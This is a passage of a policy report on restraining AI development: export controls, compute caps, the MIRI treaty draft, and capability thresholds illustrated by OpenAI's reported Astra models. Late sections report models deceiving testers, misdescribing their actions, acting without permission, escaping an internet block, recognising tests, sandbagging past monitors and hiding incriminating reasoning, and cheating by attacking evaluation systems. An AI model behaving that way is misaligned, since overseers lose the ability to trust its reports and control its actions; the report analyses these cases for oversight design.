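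But the work on communication mostly let DeepSeek keep its chips busy. The large saving came from mixture of experts. Google researchers had developed this method for language models years before the controls, and Meta adopted it for Llama 4 in April 2025. Any company that pays for chips has a reason to use it. Scarcity may have led DeepSeek to adopt it earlier or develop it further, but the method would have spread without export controls.

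V3 is also weak evidence about the stricter limits of 2023. DeepSeek used chips that had the H100's full processing speed and were allowed under the 2022 rule, and it kept them after further sales became illegal. Export controls restrict new purchases, not chips already in the country, so they take years to have their full effect. Smuggled chips and computing rented from data centres abroad also weaken the controls, but those are failures of enforcement. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule that addresses rented computing.

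### Why the gap can remain

The other interpretation is that efficiency gains helped both countries, so China remained behind. DeepSeek published V3's weights and explained its methods, and American companies could use the same methods on more chips. If the United States has N chips, China has M, and both get the same capability a from each, then:

US total / Chinese total = (N × a) / (M × a) = N / M

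An algorithmic gain that both countries adopt raises both totals and leaves their ratio unchanged. Whether better algorithms defeat a hardware limit therefore depends on what the limit is for. An absolute limit, meant to keep a country below a fixed level of capability, fails once M × a passes that level. A relative limit can hold even as both countries improve, because it is meant to keep one behind the other.

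A lead in compute translates into a lead in time, by the same formula that gives the life of a fixed cap. If the United States has R times as much effective compute for training, and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the lag in years is:

t = ln R / ln G

With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold or sixfold, G is 12 or 24.

| American advantage in compute | Lag if G = 12 | Lag if G = 24 |
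|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 9 months |
| 25 times | 16 months | 12 months |

Measurements of the gap fit this fairly well. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Its 2025 survey of AI supercomputers put about 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China, a five-to-one ratio that implies a lag of six to eight months. The close match may be partly luck, because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing power and the two countries may not devote the same share of theirs to training.

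The evidence is against the claim that V3 erased the American lead, but it cannot show how much of that lead, if any, came from the controls. American companies had more money and an earlier start, so they would probably have led anyway. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distilling American models, which lets them benefit from chips they were not allowed to buy.

The gap in hardware may grow. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. The 2022 rules contributed to the gap by also restricting the equipment China needs to make advanced chips. But even if China had 4 percent as much training compute as the United States, the formula gives a lag of only 12 to 16 months, and faster AI progress would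 shorten that lag.

### Absolute and relative aims in the rules

American policy has moved from an absolute aim towards a relative one. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control any chip still useful for training advanced military AI. Its 2026 conditions are partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

The rule that China may receive half as many chips as American customers applies this idea directly, because China's allowance grows with American purchases. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could have 500,000. But the bureau applies the rule to each product separately, so a company with several eligible chips gets an allowance for each, and American purchases of newer chips don't raise the allowance for the H200. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits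 Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The TPP limit of 21,000 is fixed, so it will fall further behind American chips unless the bureau raises it.

A relative limit gives little protection against a capability that is dangerous whoever has it. The United States would reach that capability first, and under the assumptions above, even a tenfold lead in compute would delay China by less than a year. An equal cap on both countries would not preserve a lead for either. If they shared every efficiency gain, they would reach the dangerous level at about the same time.

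## Proposed international caps on training compute

No government has yet accepted a cap on its own training compute, so the evidence on how one would work comes from drafts and models. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do so safely, which it says could take decades. The paper acknowledges that the political will does not exist. But it includes a full treaty text with specific numbers, so readers can check whether it would close the gap that SALT I left open.

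### The limits in the MIRI draft

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run | Above 10^22 FLOP but within the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

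The MIRI draft's main ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow, and the drafters counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit in mid-2025. They set the limit low partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. As a precedent for a limit below current levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which required navies to scrap ships.

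The lower limit on further training is aimed at models whose weights anyone can already download. Governments can't recall those weights, but they can try to stop people from improving them much. By the draft's rounded figures, DeepSeek used about 10^24 FLOP more for its reasoning model R1 than for V3, so the limit would probably have prevented the step from V3 to R1. It would have allowed smaller improvements, and people could keep running existing models.

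To train with more than 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review. Both US and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Anyone could own up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The limit is in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. The draft also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster, which makes it harder to spread one large run over many small sites.

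A new Coalition Technical Body could change these numbers. Its director-general could lower a training limit or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

The power to tighten the cap is an improvement on SALT I, which gave nobody such a power. The veto is the weak point, because the cap has to fall every year to offset efficiency gains, and a government that preferred a looser cap could block a reduction just by withholding its consent.

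### A treaty article against better algorithms

The drafters therefore also try to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research on:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train outside monitored facilities or get around the FLOP limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

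The Technical Body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

The drafters' reason is that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets it improve through the other. That reasoning would have applied equally well in 1972, when SALT I limited only launchers despite Gerard Smith's warning about diverting the arms race. Article VIII would explicitly restrict technology as well. The drafters cite SALT I, but as a precedent for promising not to interfere with the other side's monitoring.

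Article VIII and the limits on clusters and training runs together cover all three factors of AI capability: the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the capability from each FLOP. Without Article VIII, monitoring would soon become impractical. The drafters assume threefold progress a year, so the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink by the same factor. It would fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three.

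The proposal also addresses the risk of sudden jumps in efficiency. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start, so Article VIII also covers research outside machine learning.

The Technical Body would keep a list of approved techniques, and runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. If a laboratory secretly found a better method, inspectors might detect it when the laboratory tried to use it at scale. Like the limits on missile tests, this rule moves the check from the laboratory to an event that is easier to see. It would not restrict runs small enough to need no approval.

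### The earlier treaty draft

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had proposed a simpler agreement. Its main provision bans the development of AI systems above a set amount of compute. Wasil, who posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail, and the MIRI draft provides much of that detail.

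A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), explains how such a cap might come about. The United States and Britain would first impose national caps. The first country to do so would then draft a treaty, under which an international body would enforce a global cap. The signatories would meet at least once a year to share information about risks and discuss whether to change the limit.

A yearly meeting might be enough if efficiency grew threefold a year and the governments agreed each time. It would be too slow if a single discovery brought two years of progress at once, but the emergency power in the MIRI draft could allow a response within days.

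### How much compute new algorithms need

A ban on efficiency research would matter less if a compute cap already held that research back. The launcher freeze didn't restrict MIRV research, because engineers developed MIRVs in laboratories and on test ranges, not in operational silos. AI researchers use compute to test their ideas, so a compute cap also limits their research.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Meta and DeepSeek had used these innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had explained the training in detail. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total compute for all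 the models trained in its experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. When a paper left out a figure, he sometimes got it from the researchers.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments, FLOP | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments of words | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | Adjusts a model's weights during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
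| Transformer | Processes all parts of a text together | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.2 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in a transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 51 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. One H100 at half its peak speed could repeat all the original transformer experiments in about a day. ZeRO illustrates why Barnett measured hardware separately, since showing that it worked required many chips but not training a whole model.

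Barnett then counted how many innovations would have remained possible under various caps. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half. Capping hardware at eight H100s would also have ruled out about half, though not necessarily the same ones. GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and both caps are tighter than the levels at which the MIRI draft begins to require monitoring. Under the draft's limits on chips and training, unmonitored researchers could therefore still have made many of these innovations, and only Article VIII would have restricted them.

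Losing half the innovations would still slow progress substantially. If each innovation added equally to efficiency, threefold progress a year would fall to √3, or about 1.7-fold, and a capability that needs 100 times the capped compute would take about eight years to fit under the cap instead of four. But researchers under a cap would adapt, as Barnett points out. They would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and let their hardware run for longer. They might also look for other innovations that suit small models. The true slowdown from such tight caps would probably be smaller.

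He may have underestimated the effect because of other gaps in the data. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and many also leave out the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The study covers only the pretraining of open models, and companies with secret methods may have needed far more compute to find them.

Research is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the total used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than the compute a dollar could buy, so cheaper chips don't explain the whole increase. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. A cap at those levels could by then slow research noticeably, though it would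 still allow much of today's work.

The study counts a new way to split text and the transformer as one innovation each, although their effects on efficiency were very different. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its estimated gain appears only in large training runs. A cap could therefore let researchers discover a method but prevent anyone from using it at the scale where it helps most. Barnett's evidence shows that a compute cap would not stop algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show how much the cap would slow that progress, because the study doesn't measure how much each innovation improved efficiency.

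### Verifying a ban on research

If a cap leaves most research possible, governments have to find the prohibited work directly, which is harder than counting chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. People who reported violations could get asylum.

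The drafters think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The drafters concede that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. A mainstream project might too, since the transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

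Barnett adds that researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government might also deny inspectors access to its classified programmes, whether or not it had anything to hide. Because there are few top researchers, rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. This way of detecting secret projects would not work if AI systems could do the research themselves, and inspectors would then have to watch how people use the chips they already have. The MIRI drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially, but that judgement needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

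The ban would also restrict free inquiry. The drafters call limits on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend this one as necessary. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts information about weapons from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. The drafters also cite American export rules that treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996. That example supports opponents of the ban equally well, because the government loosened those controls as civilian demand for encryption grew.

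Safe and dangerous work are also hard to separate, because a better way of adjusting weights helps both a model that reads medical scans and a general-purpose one. The drafters answer that officials could keep the ban narrow and change what it covers as they learned more. But then a university could not be sure that a project legal in January would still be legal in June.

### What governments could not reverse

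Barnett argues in his 2026 paper that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that would make a regime like MIRI's harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He thinks they could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, but would find it difficult to recover chips that had spread to many owners and almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress.

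Compute caps have a serious limitation that the arms treaties did not, because they can't undo algorithmic progress. Navies could scrap battleships, and START II would have removed warheads from Soviet-designed missiles already in their silos, but published algorithms remain available. Since better algorithms need less compute to get the same result, a late cap would have to be lower than an early one to have the same effect.

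A dangerous model would be even harder to deal with than a dangerous algorithm. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, Barnett writes, but a few chips could be enough to run it. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters, which they could ignore if only training were dangerous. A government that deleted the model also could not prove to a rival that no copies remained. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves many copies on different machines.

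Barnett recommends steps that stop short of a cap, such as tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and making companies report what their models can do. These would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI a little. His ratings are judgements, and his paper is not independent support for the MIRI draft, because he helped write it. His argument for acting early is still persuasive for algorithms, where the loss is permanent, but it is weaker for chips, which wear out and need replacing.

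### A growing stock of chips

Even a perfect ban on research would leave a second problem if countries kept buying chips for permitted uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in which neither side's models improve but both sides' compute keeps growing. A country that secretly broke the agreement later in the pause would have more compute than one that broke it at the start, so its rival would have less time to respond.

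In Gan's main example, two countries plan to pause for 36 months under these assumptions:

- The follower begins six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months.
- Compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.
- Inspectors have the same chance of finding a secret programme each month, and more spending raises that chance.
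- If they find it before the follower catches up, the leader resumes work at once and both countries race.
- The leader could secretly break away too, but the follower would always have 12 months to respond.

Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. A mutual pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, honesty pays as long as

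2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which means that p must be at least about 32 percent. With m discoveries expected per month and w months in which to make one, p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383 / w. A shorter response time therefore requires more intense monitoring.

Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that makes more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. At that rate, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months.

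| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The response time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a secret advance would outweigh the benefit of the pause for either country. The gap between their models has not changed, so a rival watching only the models would have no warning.

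The date is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The date moves to month 10.9 if either compute doubles every three months or the leader needs two months to restart its work. An agreement that also requires both countries to do the same safety research lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

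Gan warns that month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The date follows directly from the values assigned to the outcomes, and no data support those values. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in the same example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind temporarily but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

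The general mechanism is more convincing than the date. If the agreement stopped compute from growing, the response time would stop shrinking. Article VI of the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit yearly chip production for a similar reason, to keep countries from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. The draft makes this limit optional, but Gan's model suggests that in a long pause it should be compulsory, or that inspections should become stricter as the stock of chips grows.

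### Raising or ending a cap

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should relax a cap like MIRI's. He assumes that a limit on training compute "will not pause AI development" by itself, even if set below the amount developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

Finke looked at how earlier treaties end, including the Washington Naval Treaty, START I and the ABM Treaty. None of them sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover withdrawal by a single country. In choosing such conditions for an AI agreement, he gives most weight to how well they track the real risk, then to preserving each country's freedom of action, then to ease of checking, and last to whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

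A cap with a fixed expiry date is easy to check, but it would end whether or not AI had become safe. Companies could also spend its last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk better, though a government might disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it. Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would hold for a fixed period, and an organisation founded at the start would then set conditions for safe development.

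Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre so far, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began building one. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice. A shorter period protects countries against outsiders, but gives the other members less time to react when one leaves.

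Finke treats relaxing the cap as a series of deliberate increases. But efficiency gains relax a cap even if nobody changes it, so an agreement without a research ban needs a rule for lowering the cap at least as urgently as one for raising it.

### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Dodge and Hochberg make a more basic objection, that counting and capping do not suit a general-purpose technology. A missile launcher has one use, and a country that gives one up loses only military power. The same AI chips can serve a hospital, a bank or an army, so a limit on them also restricts civilian uses, which a launcher freeze never did. It is also hard to tell from the number of chips which of these uses a country has in mind.

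The MIRI draft partly addresses this objection. It would let companies keep running existing models and let officials exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits. The drafters accept that the agreement would still give up many benefits of better general-purpose AI, but think the danger justifies the loss. They would rather limit what a model can do, but chose to limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, which is also the main difficulty with limits based on capability tests.

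Daley offers a partial reply in *Proving the Negative*. He thinks compute is a usable warning sign of dangerous development but not a permanent proxy for it. A large training run can alert other countries even if the amount of compute does not show exactly how dangerous the model will be. This argument supports a compute limit lasting a few years better than one lasting decades. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, more than twice the American threshold.

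## Limits on AI based on tests and measured capability

A limit on what a model can do in a test applies however the model was built, so it does not loosen when training gets cheaper. The ABM Treaty and SALT II similarly used missile tests to decide which rules applied to a weapon. To copy them, AI regulators would need a comparable event that others can observe and that happens early enough to be useful.

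### What corresponds to a flight test

Missile flight tests came before deployment, rivals could watch them from outside, and no country would rely on a missile it had never flown. Four stages of AI development share some of these features.

| Stage | Who can observe it | Does the dangerous model exist yet? | Can a developer do it on a small scale, unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Rivals can see the buildings, power use and chip purchases | Not at the start, but possibly before the end | Not for today's leading models, but this gets easier as efficiency improves |
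| Large experiment to validate a new method | The developer; outsiders see only a busy cluster | No, but the method does | Often |
| Evaluation during training | The developer and anyone it lets in | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluation before release | The developer and anyone it lets in | Yes | Yes |

The training run is the easiest to see, but a developer could split it between companies or countries. Daley treats that as a problem of working out whose compute belongs to which run. He also cautions that inspectors get no warning if they discover a run after someone has copied the model, so he wants chips to report on their use during training. A flight test uses up a missile and gives its designers data, while a training run produces the model itself, so training is closer to building a missile than to testing one.

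The validation experiment, a small-scale check that a new method works, is closest in purpose to a flight test. A company usually runs one before it spends months on a large run, so a limit on these experiments would take effect before any dangerous model existed. But Barnett's study found that many of them can run on a few chips, and from outside even a big one looks like ordinary commercial work.

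Developers save copies of a model during training and can test each one. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. If a company kept its actual compute constant, its effective compute would double every 3.6 months if its algorithms improved tenfold a year, or every 7.6 months if they improved threefold. A trigger based on effective compute keeps up with algorithmic progress, but outsiders can't calculate effective compute without knowing the company's methods.

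When a company evaluates a model before release, the model is already finished, employees may be using it, and a thief could copy it. The evaluation may also miss problems that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. A limit that applies only at release also leaves a company free to use the model for its own research.

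### Capability thresholds

A capability-based limit specifies a capability, a test for it and a required response. Several leading AI developers have written such limits into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares three of these policies. All three provide for evaluations that try to bring out a model's full abilities, typically during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Developers can change those conditions, however, and Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause.

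OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity it has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions without a person guiding it through the work:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them
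- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI responds to a Critical designation with stronger safeguards, both during a model's development and before its release. The company wrote the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

California law gives these policies some force by requiring large developers to follow the plans they publish. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

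### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI therefore acted before tests had settled whether Astra had these capabilities, which is a sensible way to apply a threshold to a model that already exists and may be dangerous.

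OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident in July. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored.

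The formal designation came on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the evidence for it. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

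Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra wrote a file that, when opened in the browser, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI based the designation on both this work and the benchmark scores.

Two days later OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Other filters could still block requests that the model did not refuse.

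Crossing the Critical threshold thus delayed Astra and restricted who could use its most dangerous abilities, but it didn't prevent the release. In this report's terms, it worked like a compute threshold rather than a cap. The restrictions limited customers' access but left the model's abilities intact, so OpenAI's own staff, or someone who stole the weights, could in principle have used all of them. The company encrypted saved copies of the model partly for this reason.

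### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The trigger this time was the model's conduct. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

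The new model was also less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the user's instructions. A test of capability alone would have missed this problem, because persistence makes a model more useful and could have raised its score.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a large loss, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back until they met its standards. Those standards included no published pass mark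 that outsiders could check.

### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed an earlier check. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases are structured arguments that safety-critical industries have traditionally used to support deploying a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI would apply the idea to training, when the system is still changing.

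Under an ordinary threshold, training continues unless testing reveals something alarming, whereas a safety case requires the developer to justify continuing. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

An incident eight days earlier shows why operating practices belong in the document. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false. If this alert counted as urgent, the monitoring worked but staff responded too slowly.

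OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November it had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. But the company still wrote the argument and decided whether to accept it, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator.

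### Thresholds in automated AI research

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed limits tied to how far AI systems have taken over AI research. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The institute found the term vague and proposed a more exact definition. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing models.

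This proposal addresses capability per unit more directly than a compute cap does, because automated research is one of the most likely reasons algorithmic progress might speed up. It would not limit the number of chips. The institute expects that AI might still improve much faster than it does today under this system, so the aim is to prevent dangerous jumps rather than to hold capability at a fixed level.

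The institute does not say where the thresholds should be, and the evidence it reviews shows how hard they would be to set. It reports that Anthropic's measurements show a new, faster trend since the company's Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A threshold based on the speed of progress might therefore already have been crossed by one measure and not by the other. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, but in a simple METR model, more than 99 percent of the tasks are automated by 2032. Outsiders also can't see how a company divides work between people and models, which is why the institute's first recommendations concern transparency.

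### How much a score depends on the test

A capability threshold needs a score that means the same thing each time. Current scores often don't, partly because they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, passes it information and manages its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed.

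If a rule took effect at 80 percent, whether it applied to Astra would depend on the harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. A regulator worried about danger should care more about the higher score, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will use the best software available. Even that score is a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may write a better harness later.

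Tests can also become too easy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50 percent. If a model still completes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

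A rule that took effect at a horizon of 40 hours therefore could not have been checked with those tasks. New tasks take a long time to make and would soon be too short. If horizons double every seven months, the rate the Institute for Progress uses, a 16-hour horizon becomes about 170 hours after two years. If they double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), it becomes 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. To calibrate the longest tasks, METR would have to find experts willing to spend that long on each one.

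### Models that recognise tests

A missile does not fly differently because someone is watching, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose that a model breaks its rules in 2 percent of real tasks, and that it recognises three quarters of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see violations in only 0.5 percent of cases:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

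Running more tests does not correct this error. By the same arithmetic as for missile flights, about 3,000 tests without a violation would normally give 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is below 0.1 percent, but they provide little evidence about behavior outside tests if the model can distinguish tests from other tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which the company calls metagaming. Its partial remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

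Less reassuringly, the same document reports that when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in evaluations, it did so without the company's monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than Sol to mention incriminating facts in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still matter for a capability limit, because a model that can hide an ability can score below any threshold set for it.

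Two well-designed tests can also give opposite results about which of two models is safer. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation. The Next Web reported the rates as 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

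These results are consistent because the tasks were different. Astra is also the more skilled model, and completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. But a regulator who had seen only one test would have ranked the two models wrongly for the other situation. OpenAI changed some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of the launch, according to the system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026).

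Tests can be dangerous too, since some evaluations in 2026 led to real intrusions into other organisations' computer systems.

### What a rival can check

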